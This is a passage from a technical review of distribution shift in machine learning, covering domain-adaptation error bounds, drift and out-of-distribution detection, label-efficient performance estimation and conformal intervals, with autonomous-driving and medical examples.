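In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, gives an example in which even a billion miles of testing barely help. He imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. A billion test miles would then produce about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the testers will see each kind about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the testers will see about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

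A developer can tell which case applies by counting how many surprises are repeats, since the total number of surprises is about the same in both. With 100 kinds, nearly every surprise resembles an earlier one. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises occur only once, and the Good–Turing estimate gives a 99% chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. The developer can therefore use the test log to judge whether fixing one problem at a time is likely to work, provided the testers can recognize when two surprises are of the same kind.

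Whether real roads resemble the second case is an empirical question, and Koopman left it open in 2018. On a slide that year, he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", which here means a very large number of rare events that together carry substantial risk. His post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution "could" prevent developers from ever making a car safe enough by repeatedly driving it and fixing its failures.

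He is more confident in a recent article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, mainly because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably a pedestrian about to cross, and the car should stop and then go. If the sign is on a loose pole, the person is probably directing traffic, and the car should stay put until the sign turns. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs all appear in any reasonable training set, but the combination may not. Twenty yes-or-no features produce over a million combinations, but many of these won't change what the car should do, so the total overstates the number of separate problems.

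Koopman also defines an edge case so broadly that any mistake without an equipment fault counts as one. Edge cases therefore cause failures by definition, and the term doesn't distinguish rare conditions from common ones that the model handles badly. Developers need this distinction because more driving will soon reveal failures in common conditions but may never reveal those in rare ones.

Simulation can reduce the mileage needed for testing. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, ran a complete driving system in simulated traffic, using a form of importance sampling. Importance sampling generates dangerous situations more often than they really occur and corrects for this with weights, so if a dangerous type of merge appears 1,000 times too often, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Rare combinations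 of known conditions can then be studied with far fewer simulations. But the method depends on estimates of how often situations really occur, and a simulator without floods will never produce one. Koopman makes the same point in a slide on simulation: "Only tests things you have thought of!"

### A bound on the error in a named condition

Once somebody has named a condition, such as night, the developer wants to know the model's error there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, developed the best-known theoretical answer, an upper bound for models that choose between two labels. Leaving out the corrections for limited samples, it is

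R_use(f) ≤ R_train(f) + D + λ.

The terms are as follows.

- R_train(f) is the model's error rate on the training distribution. An ordinary test set with labels gives a good estimate.
- D measures the distance between the two input distributions. Take any two models g and h that the developer's method could have produced, and compare how often they disagree in training and in use. D is the largest such difference, max |P_use(g(X) ≠ h(X)) − P_train(g(X) ≠ h(X))|. Calculating it requires inputs from both distributions but no labels.
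- λ is the error of the best single model for both distributions, min [R_train(g) + R_use(g)], where g ranges over the same models. It contains R_use(g), so measuring it requires labels from the new condition.

To prove the bound, let g* be the best single model. In use, f can be wrong only if g* is wrong or the two disagree, so R_use(f) ≤ R_use(g*) + P_use(f ≠ g*). The rate of disagreement in use is at most D higher than in training. In training, f and g* can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so the training disagreement rate is at most R_train(f) + R_train(g*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

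In the earlier example of day and night, the detector missed 1.95% of pedestrians in testing, where 5% of them appeared at night, and 10.5% in use, where half did. If the method is flexible enough to produce two models that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image, D is 45 percentage points. Even if a perfect model exists, so that λ = 0, the bound is

1.95% + 45% + 0 ≈ 47%.

The bound is correct but not very informative. If training contained no night images and deployment contained only night images, D would be 100 points, and the bound would allow an error rate of 100%. For large neural networks, which can usually distinguish between conditions, the bound is more useful for explaining what a prediction of failure depends on than for making one.

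Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) presents a related bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the correct labels in the two settings. Under strict covariate shift this difference is zero, and the remaining terms need no new labels. But this version uses the total variation distance, which is also 100% when the two sets of inputs do not overlap. The developer also has to assume that the correct labels haven't changed, which they can't check using unlabelled images.

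### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can do without λ in general, even under covariate shift. They study what a learner must assume when it has labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new condition.

A constructed example shows why. Each camera frame contains one shape, either darker or brighter than the road. Half of the shapes are dark, both by day and at night. The developer has labelled frames only from the day, but plenty of unlabelled frames from the night. The table shows two possible worlds, A and B, which differ only in what the shapes are at night.

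| | Dark shape | Bright shape |
|---|---|---|
| Day, in both worlds | Pedestrian | Road sign |
| Night, in world A | Pedestrian | Road sign |
| Night, in world B | Shadow | Pedestrian, lit by headlights |

The complete frame shows whether it is day or night, so each frame has the same correct label in both worlds, as covariate shift requires.

Suppose the detector can use only the shape's relative brightness. It learns to classify dark shapes as pedestrians and makes no mistakes by day. D is zero because dark and bright shapes are equally common in both conditions. At night, the detector is always right in world A and always wrong in world B. The labelled day frames and unlabelled night frames are identical in the two worlds, so no calculation on them can distinguish 0% error from 100%. λ accounts for the entire difference, since it is 0% in world A and 100% in world B.

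A more flexible detector could also use the light level. Some version of it would then make no mistakes in either condition, so λ would be zero in both worlds. But D would be 100 points, because two versions can agree on every day frame and disagree on every night frame, and the training labels still do not show which version is right at night. Covariate shift is therefore not enough for a guarantee when only D or only λ is small. The bound gives a guarantee when both are small.

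One popular approach tries to reduce D by training a network whose internal features look the same in both conditions. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the error on the old data is small, but the model still fails on the new data. The brightness-only detector in world B is another counterexample, because discarding the light level made day and night look alike but also removed the information the detector needed to tell them apart.

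Unlabelled data can still help if the developer makes stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, assumes that the training and deployment distributions are strongly related and that a small class of models contains a correct one. Even then, the total amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of that data can be unlabelled data from the new condition, which is usually much cheaper than labelled data.

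These theorems are about guarantees that hold in every possible world. A developer may still reasonably think world A more likely than world B, because pedestrians look somewhat alike by day and at night. How far to trust such reasoning depends on how real models behave.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also have higher accuracy on shifted data, often in a nearly linear relation. This held for variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife camera photographs and a synthetic task of judging an object's position. It also held across different network designs, settings, training times and amounts of training data. The correlation was more precise than existing theory would predict.

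The results that D'Amour and colleagues reported for ResNet-50 and the larger network BiT illustrate how a developer could use such a line. On ordinary ImageNet photographs the two averaged 75.9% and 86.2%, and on ObjectNet's unusual scenes 25.9% and 52.0%. Each additional point on ordinary photographs thus goes with about 2.5 points on ObjectNet. A third network with 80% on ordinary photographs should get roughly

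25.9% + 2.5 × 4.1 ≈ 36%

on ObjectNet. Two points always lie on a line, so this shows only how the calculation works, and a real prediction would need more models.

The calculation also needs labelled ObjectNet images, and somebody must already have tested the first two networks on them. Without any labels from the new condition, the finding still suggests choosing the model with the best ordinary test score, but a developer can't use it to predict how well that model will do or, for example, whether it is safe at night.

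Even the ranking becomes unreliable when the candidates have similar scores. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs. The line would predict a standard deviation of about 0.25 points on ObjectNet, and D'Amour and colleagues found 0.2. On pixelated photographs, it would predict about 0.35 points, but they found 2.4. The line may describe the difference between weak and strong networks but miss most of the variation among networks with similar scores.

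Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations on some artificially degraded images and on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Platte and colleagues found a more recent exception in their mine experiment, where a network's rank on a random split had almost no relation to its rank on a new phone.

Accuracy on old and new data can even be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled or otherwise noisy data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. A plausible mechanism is that a model fits the wrong labels by relying on incidental details, which then cause errors when conditions change. The model with the best test score would then be among the worst for the new conditions. Large real datasets commonly contain both label errors and irrelevant features, so a developer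 can't dismiss this as artificial, although the original finding of a positive correlation shows that it is far from universal.

### Estimating error from unlabelled data

If the developer has unlabelled inputs from the new condition, several methods can estimate how well the model will perform there. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reviews these methods. One is importance weighting, explained earlier. Others use the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer.

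In a simple version of this method, the developer uses labelled test images to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 95% of them, and 95% of its answers have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. The developer then applies the same threshold to the new images. If 88% of the answers are above it, the estimated accuracy is 88%. The method works well if the model's confidence falls at about the same rate as its accuracy. In world B, the brightness-only detector would be just as confident at night as by day, so its estimated accuracy would be 100% when its true accuracy was zero.

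*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls estimating performance "ill-posed" when the new distribution can differ arbitrarily from the old one, and relies on explicit assumptions to make the problem manageable. Its method finds the distribution closest to the training distribution among those that match chosen statistics of the new inputs. Choosing the closest one keeps the weights from varying too much. If the only statistic were the share of night images, this would reproduce the weights of 0.53 and 10 from the day and night example. The method gives a stable answer partly because it ignores differences outside the chosen statistics. If glare makes the model fail and no statistic reflects glare, the estimate will miss those failures.

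Missing labels in the old data may also cause problems. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies covariate shift when only some outcomes are observed, as when a clinic knows the true diagnosis only for lesions that doctors biopsied. If doctors biopsy 80% of suspicious-looking lesions and 10% of harmless-looking ones, the usual remedy is to count each result from the first group 1.25 times and each from the second 10 times, before applying the weights for the shift. This assumes that the decision to biopsy depended only on information in the dataset, which would be false if a doctor acted on an unrecorded remark by the patient.

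*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that researchers have mainly studied such methods under strong assumptions about the source of a change, and it considers cases in which the population and the data quality change together. Kopanitsa's sepsis system faced such a case if its patients changed while more of its inputs went missing. A method that attributes the whole difference to new patients would then reweight the old patients' data, even though a slow laboratory caused part of the problem.

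### TRACE

A company that adapts its model to new conditions also needs to know whether the new version still works in the old ones. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem under covariate shift. In its example, a medical model from Hospital A is updated with images from Hospital B's scanners and must not get worse for Hospital A's patients. TRACE bounds how much the model's risk on the old data can change. The bound is the sum of the gaps between measured and true performance, the difference between the old and new models' outputs, and a penalty for the shift.

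The shift penalty bears most directly on predicting failures in a new condition. For a fixed model f,

|R_use(f) − R_train(f)| ≤ L · W.

W is the smallest average distance the training inputs would have to move to match the new ones. L is the fastest rate at which the model's loss can change as an input moves. If W is 0.2 and L is 0.5, the risk can change by at most 0.1. L is hard to estimate because it has to hold for every input, including those in regions with no training data. TRACE estimates it from the 99th percentile of the rates on held-out examples. If those examples all come from the old conditions, the estimate can be wrong. For instance, the earlier curves y = x² + c · max(0, x − 1) all give the same estimate of L between 0 and 1, however large their errors at x = 2.

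In their main test, Anjidani and colleagues started with a network trained on photographs and tried to predict which of 20 replacements adapted to sketches would do harm on photographs. The TRACE score had a rank correlation of 0.944 with the change in risk, and an AUC of 1.000 for separating harmful replacements from harmless ones at the chosen threshold. The network's ordinary confidence already had an AUC of 0.980. With 20 candidates there are at most 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless replacement, so TRACE ranked at most about two more pairs correctly than confidence did.

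Another of their experiments is less favourable than they suggest. They compared two ways of choosing paintings to label, and warn that one greatly changed the model's outputs, which they treat as a sign of instability. After 250 labels, that method had the higher measure of output change (66.56 against 44.68), but its change in risk on the old data was smaller (4.48 against 5.11).

The theoretical example also contains an error. Anjidani and colleagues claim that in ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, the true change in risk grows in proportion to a small shift, as their bound does. Their formula for the coefficients implies that it grows with the square of the shift. With one input, a true coefficient of 1 and a penalty of 1, a shift of 0.1 changes the risk by 0.0025 and a shift of 0.2 changes it by 0.0097, nearly four times as much. The bound remains valid,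 but it is much looser for small shifts than they claim. TRACE looks useful as a warning about bad updates, but it has not been shown to predict how an existing model will perform in a new condition.

### What a few labels add

A developer can tell world A from world B with a single labelled night frame, but not with unlabelled ones. Real cases need more than one label, but often not many. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether the detector misses 2%, 20% or 60% of pedestrians at night. Out of 50 labelled night pedestrians, it would miss about 1, 10 or 30, so the three rates would be easy to tell apart.

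A few labels are much less informative about rare failures. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled pedestrians without a miss. The labelled images also have to represent the new condition, so 50 pedestrians under street lamps would not establish how well the detector performs on a dark country road.

Prediction-powered inference gets more out of a small number of labels by combining them with unlabelled data. Suppose that the model's confidence on 10,000 unlabelled night images implies an error rate of 12%. On 200 labelled ones it implies 13%, but the real error rate is 21%. The confidence is therefore too optimistic by about 8 points, and the corrected estimate is

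12% + (21% − 13%) = 20%.

This is more precise than using the 200 labels alone if the confidence at least roughly indicates which answers are wrong. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to cases where the labelled and unlabelled inputs have different distributions. The developer then has to decide whether the estimate should describe the labelled cases, the unlabelled ones or both together, because the error rate may differ between them.

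Labels can also show where an old model remains reliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second, simpler model to predict whether the old one is right. In one of its constructed examples, the old model's chance of being right is 1 − q · x, where x is one of the inputs. If x measures darkness from 0 to 1 and q is 0.4, the old model is always right in full light and right 60% of the time in complete darkness. Estimating this decline takes far less data than training a new detector, which may overfit a small sample and make wrong predictions with high confidence. The example suits the method because the decline is smooth and depends on only one input.

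A developer who retrains the model can minimise a weighted average of its errors on a large old dataset and a small new one, and *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* analyses this method. The old data give a more stable fit but describe the wrong conditions.

The predictions open to a developer before deployment therefore depend on the data as follows.

| Data from the new condition | What the developer can predict | What the prediction depends on |
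|---|---|---|
| None | How often unseen kinds of condition will appear; perhaps which of several clearly different models will do best | Future use resembling the logged use; accuracy on old and new data rising together |
| Unlabelled inputs | How far the inputs have moved; an estimate of the model's error | Unchanged labels, plus enough overlap with the old inputs or confidence that stays informative |
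| A few labels | Whether the error is large, and roughly how large | Labelled examples that represent the condition |

A developer can usually collect and label a few hundred examples of a known condition, such as night or fog, before deployment, and so rarely has a good reason to rely on the weaker predictions in the first two rows. This is not possible for a condition that nobody has thought of.

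## Can a running system detect that its inputs have changed?

A running system may still detect a condition that nobody anticipated before deployment. A monitor can score each input separately and flag unusual ones, or it can compare a stream of recent inputs with older data to see whether the mix has changed. These tasks need different methods. When a pedestrian detector's inputs go from 5% night images to 50%, no single night image is unusual, because the training data contained others like it. A single frame of a flooded road barely changes the statistics of a month's driving, but the flood could endanger the people in the car.

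### A two-sample test

The standard way to detect a change in a stream of inputs is a two-sample test, which measures how unlikely a difference this large between two sets of inputs would be if both came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many versions of the test on small images. A simple version for the pedestrian detector works as follows.

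1. The developer sets aside a reference sample of n images that the model did not train on.
2. The developer collects m images from use. They need no labels.
3. A program reduces each image to a few numbers, because tests on thousands of pixel values have little power. One option is to use the model's own output, such as its confidence in its answer.
4. The program compares the two sets of numbers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is Z = max |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|, where F(z) is the share of images that score z or less.
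5. The program raises an alarm if Z exceeds a threshold. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m).

Suppose the detector's confidence is below 0.8 on 10% of day images and 60% of night images. If the share of night images rises from 5% to 50%, the share of all images below 0.8 rises from 12.5% to 35%, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. The threshold for detecting a change is about 19 points for two samples of 100 images and 27 points for two samples of 50, so a test would typically detect this change with the larger samples but not with the smaller ones.

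A model with ten categories produces ten scores per image, and testing each one separately gives ten chances of a false alarm. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which here means testing each score at a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%. For samples of 100, that raises the detection threshold to about 24 points, so the tests would miss the change in the example. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found that separate tests with this correction did about as well as a more elaborate test on all the scores together.

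The best method tested used the model's output probabilities. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the detection rates were 25% and 66%.

Reducing the images can also hide a change completely. In the earlier example of worlds A and B, the brightness-only detector's outputs would have the same distribution by day and at night, so a test on them would detect no change, even in world B, where every answer at night was wrong. A test on the light level would raise an alarm at nightfall in both worlds, even though the detector made no mistakes in world A.

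Detectors also raise alarms about harmless shifts in real data. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which made no important difference to the classifier. To find out whether a shift does harm, they suggest training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then labelling the images it most confidently classifies as new and checking the original classifier's predictions on those. This requires some labels, but far fewer than a full test.

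### Repeated checks

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If a manufacturer runs an independent test every month and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) demonstrates the problem for a monitor that recalculates an ordinary confidence bound as each new result arrives. The manufacturer could divide the 5% among all future checks, in shares that shrink with the square of the check's number. But the thirtieth check would get only about 0.003%, so it would detect only very large changes. This correction is also stricter than necessary when each check reuses the earlier data, because the checks then tend to make the same mistakes.

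Podkopaev and Ramdas instead track the model's error rate directly. From a labelled test set, they calculate an upper bound U on the error rate before deployment. As labelled results arrive from use, they update a lower bound L_t on the error rate there, and they raise an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. L_t is a special kind of bound that has a high probability of staying below the true error rate at every check, however many there are. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

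The method can be slow when the increase is close to the limit. Suppose the detector missed 2% of pedestrians in testing, U is 4.5% and ε is 5 percentage points. The alarm sounds when L_t passes 9.5%. An ordinary one-off bound would typically pass that level after about 56 labelled pedestrians if the true miss rate in use is 20%, but after about 3,600 if it is 10.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound needs more in both cases because it has to remain valid at every check.

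The method takes even longer to detect a rise in the error rate after a long good record, because it tracks the average since deployment. If the miss rate is 2% for the first 10,000 pedestrians and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 7,100 pedestrians to reach 9.5%. Starting a new test at every case avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee on false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ cases, or 20 cases when δ is 5%.

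A monitor that tracks errors has the advantage of ignoring harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas applied several distortions to handwritten digits, and only moving the digits within the frame consistently did serious harm, although a person would probably consider that the mildest distortion. On photographs with artificial fog, only the heaviest of three levels consistently caused a significant loss in performance. They also tried an older sequential method that tests for any departure from identically distributed data, and it responded in much the same way to slow harmless drift as to slow harmful drift.

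All of this requires labels, which may come late or never. In Kopanitsa's sepsis system, they could be delayed by 14 days. With that delay, a hospital that makes 100 predictions a day would make 1,400 more before it learned whether the first was right. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but passes safely, the error may never be labeled.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimates from a second model and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for that model's mistakes. It reports good results on several real datasets. But the method cannot work for every shift, because no estimate from unlabelled night images could distinguish world A from world B.

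### Simulated shifts in retinal photographs

Makers of medical devices must legally monitor their products after approval, so medicine is a natural place to use these tests. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tried three of them on 130,486 retinal photographs from Californian hospitals. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy and simulated changes by restricting the new sample to one group, such as women or patients with other eye diseases.

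Their best test trains a classifier to distinguish reference photographs from new ones, then checks whether the classifier beats guessing on photographs it has not seen. If it gets 60 out of 100 right, for instance, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is under 3%. The table gives the detection rates after training the classifier on 1,000 reference and 1,000 new photographs, along with the retinopathy network's results in each group. For all patients, the network's accuracy over the five disease grades was 0.87 and its sensitivity to disease that needs a referral was 0.66.

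| New photographs come only from | Detected with 50 | Detected with 100 | Detected with 500 | Network's accuracy | Network's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| The lowest acceptable image quality | 47% | 81% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Women | 4% | 8% | 4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The detection rate for women was no better than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. With 30,000 training photographs it rose to 79%, while the other two tests never detected the change. A shift to photographs too poor to interpret, which were absent from the reference data, was much easier to detect and required 100 photographs from each side for training and about 50 for the test.

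The detection rate reflects how different the photographs look, which is a poor guide to harm. The shift in the table that was easiest to detect raised the network's sensitivity but lowered its accuracy over the five grades. A shift to only White patients was more worrying, because sensitivity for them was 0.54. The classifier detected that shift reliably after training on just 100 photographs from each side. Sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across all ethnic groups, although the lowest figure comes from a group with only 261 test images.

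Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a shift does not always reduce performance, and they treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. They also recommend trying the tests on shifts that a real product has encountered. In their simulations, each change was abrupt and complete, whereas the mix of patients at a clinic may change by a few percentage points a year. Detection rates fell when the researchers made the change in image quality weaker.

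### Scores for a single input

To flag a single input, a monitor needs a score and a threshold. The most common score is the model's confidence,

s(x) = max_k p(y = k | x),

where k runs over the possible answers. The monitor flags x when s(x) is low. Another kind of score measures the distance between x and the training data. It usually works on the network's features, which are the numbers that the network calculates just before it chooses an answer. The Mahalanobis distance compares the features e(x) with the average features μ_c of each category c:

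d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Σ describes how much the features normally vary. With a single feature, d(x) is the square of the number of standard deviations between x and the nearest category's average, so a value three standard deviations away gives a distance of 9.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither score measures whether an input comes from a new distribution. A model's confidence is low when it doesn't clearly favour one category, which also happens with ambiguous images from the training distribution. Confidence can also be high for an image unlike any in training. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features the network uses to identify dogs.

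Distance-based detection fails when the network has not learned the features that would reveal the difference. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. Larger networks had often learned the useful features, but these were mixed with many irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC by over 10 points on average, but the researchers needed examples of the new images to choose them, and features chosen for one collection could make detection worse on another. A developer who wants a sensitive detector therefore benefits from knowing which change is coming, even though the detector is meant to work without that knowledge.

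### Why no detector works in general

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in several settings no method can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably from training data alone, though they note that some of their theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. One obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. If the same image can come from either, no score can determine which one produced it.

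*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the problem can remain even when the two distributions share no inputs. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples. An input in a gap may be an ordinary case that the developer happened not to collect, or it may come from a new distribution. The training data are compatible with both possibilities, so a detector that is right in one case will be wrong in the other.

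Detection is learnable if familiar and strange inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. Any input within τ of a training example must then be familiar, and with enough examples the detector can accept nearly all familiar inputs without accepting a strange one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that properties like this may explain why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. But many covariate shifts have no such gap. Dusk falls and fog thickens gradually, so the images change continuously from familiar conditions to dangerous ones.

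### Changed conditions and new objects

In published results, "out-of-distribution detection" usually means detecting objects from new categories. *COOkeD* (2025) states the convention that a familiar object under different lighting counts as in-distribution, since the classifier should still recognize it. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark by ignoring fog, which is sensible if the classifier still works in fog but dangerous otherwise. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a test set that separates the effects of new categories and changed conditions.

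Changed conditions can also disable a detector of new objects. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested such detectors on images in which the same covariate shift, such as a change in weather, affected both familiar and new objects. The AUC of methods that rely on information about the training distribution fell to around 0.5, about chance level. The paper's own method adapts to each batch of incoming images and improved the AUC by at least 9 points under shift on the ImageNet tests.

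Methods that model the inputs seem more promising for detecting covariate shift itself than methods that use the classifier's confidence. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) studied recordings of the brain's electrical activity that the researchers had artificially disturbed. A network that classified recordings as normal or abnormal did little better than chance on the disturbed ones, yet its confidence hardly separated them from the rest. A generative model, which learns what ordinary recordings look like, was much better at detecting the disturbed ones.

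Keser, Orhan and colleagues took a similar approach to street scenes in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They used large, broadly trained image networks to extract features, and estimated how common each new image's features were in the driving system's training data. This method outperformed existing detectors on changes of weather and lighting as well as on new objects. Discarding the flagged images also improved the results of a separate network that labels the parts of a street scene, so the monitor was finding images that caused errors. Keser and colleagues present the method as preparation for unanticipated shifts, but they set the alarm threshold with a few examples of shifted images, which requires someone to anticipate at least some shifts.

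How well a detection method works also depends on the model it monitors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that were trained differently. As the versions' accuracy on ordinary inputs increased, average detection performance first improved and then got worse. A developer who retrains a model to make it more accurate should therefore retest its monitor.

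### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that one drive in 1,000 meets glare bad enough to cause a failure, and that a monitor raises an alarm on 95% of these drives and on 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 drives, 100 meet harmful glare and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. A common benchmark measure, used by Keser and colleagues among others, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and flags the other 5%. At that rate, if the detector still caught 95% of harmful drives, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare the harmful condition is.

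The example also treats a whole drive as one decision. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 54,000 frames in half an hour, and a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would mean 540 false alarms. A practical monitor has to combine evidence over many frames, but consecutive frames are so similar that it often repeats the same mistake from one to the next.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be useful. When it sounds, the probability of harmful glare is about 9% instead of 0.1%, which may justify slowing down slightly or increasing the distance to the car ahead. It would not justify an emergency stop, and a driver who gets ten false warnings for each real one will probably start to ignore them.

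### Reweighted prediction intervals

A system can report a wider margin of error when conditions change, instead of raising an alarm. Conformal prediction calculates margins of error without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. The developer measures the model's errors on labelled calibration cases that were not in its training data. If 90% of the errors are at most q, the interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus q. With a small correction for sample size, this interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

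Under covariate shift, the developer gives each calibration case its importance weight before finding q. Suppose a system estimates the distance to a pedestrian, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres by day and between 0 and 10 metres at night. If 5% of the calibration cases come from the night, the unweighted 90% margin is 1.9 metres. When half of the pedestrians appear at night, this margin is wide enough only 56% of the time. The weighted margin q solves

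0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × q/10 = 0.9,

which gives 8 metres and restores the overall figure to 90%.

But the guarantee holds only on average. An 8-metre margin is always wide enough by day but only 80% of the time at night. Singh, Sarna and colleagues, several of whom work for the reinsurer Munich Re, criticize *JAWS* in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) for treating the average guarantee as if it held for each input. They use the method in reverse. The user states how large an error is acceptable, and the method estimates the probability of a larger one, averaged over unlabelled inputs from the new conditions.

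The guarantee requires correct weights and the usual conditions for importance weighting, which are that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that every kind of input in use has some probability under the training distribution. If the calibration data contain no night cases and a night image is given a very large weight, the standard method returns an infinitely wide interval, which is useless for driving but makes the lack of evidence obvious. If the estimated weight is much too small, the method returns a narrow interval with no valid guarantee.

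### Responding to an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something can act on it in time. Tests on a stream of inputs are usually too slow to protect the cases that reveal the change. In the retinal study, the classifier trained on 1,000 new photographs and then needed another 100 for an 81% chance of detecting lower image quality. A clinic that takes 20 photographs a day would need 55 days to collect all 1,100. That delay may be acceptable if accuracy falls gradually and the manufacturer can correct it with an update, but the patients photographed during those 55 days will already have received their results.

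A car needs a monitor that reacts within seconds and a plan for responding to its alerts. Hodge and colleagues say that developers should specify the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. The options depend on what has changed. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor or noise reduction can help when a familiar object is hard to see, because the model already has a category for it. Neither helps with an animal for which the model has no category. They also warn against an overly cautious response, because a car that stopped for every object its sensors picked up would be safe in one sense but hardly usable.

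Handing control to a human works only if the warning comes early enough, which is a central issue in the investigation of Tesla's degradation detection system. A car without an attentive driver has to slow down, pull over or stop by itself, and each of these is risky in fog. For example, if fog blocks the car's cameras and it stops in a motorway lane, the drivers behind may not see it.

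## Are large general-purpose models less exposed?

Developers train general-purpose models on very broad collections of text, and often images, and customers then use them for tasks they choose. The optimistic argument is that these models should suffer less from covariate shift because fewer of their inputs lie outside their training support. A detector trained on 10,000 summer street scenes may have no training examples of a road in low sun. If one in every 10,000 web images shows such a road, a model trained on 400 million of them has 40,000 examples.

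People tend to publish the photographs that came out well and delete the ones that glare ruined. An enormous collection of web images can therefore still contain few like those a car's camera records at sunset.

### CLIP and varied training data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known early evidence for the argument that large general-purpose models are less exposed to covariate shift. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web, to match each image with its own text rather than the text of other images. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

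Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to explain why CLIP coped so well with new conditions. On ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of ImageNet's test set, most models trained on ImageNet lose 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses 6. To allow for the usual link between accuracy on old and new data, the comparison uses a measure called effective robustness:

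ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f)),

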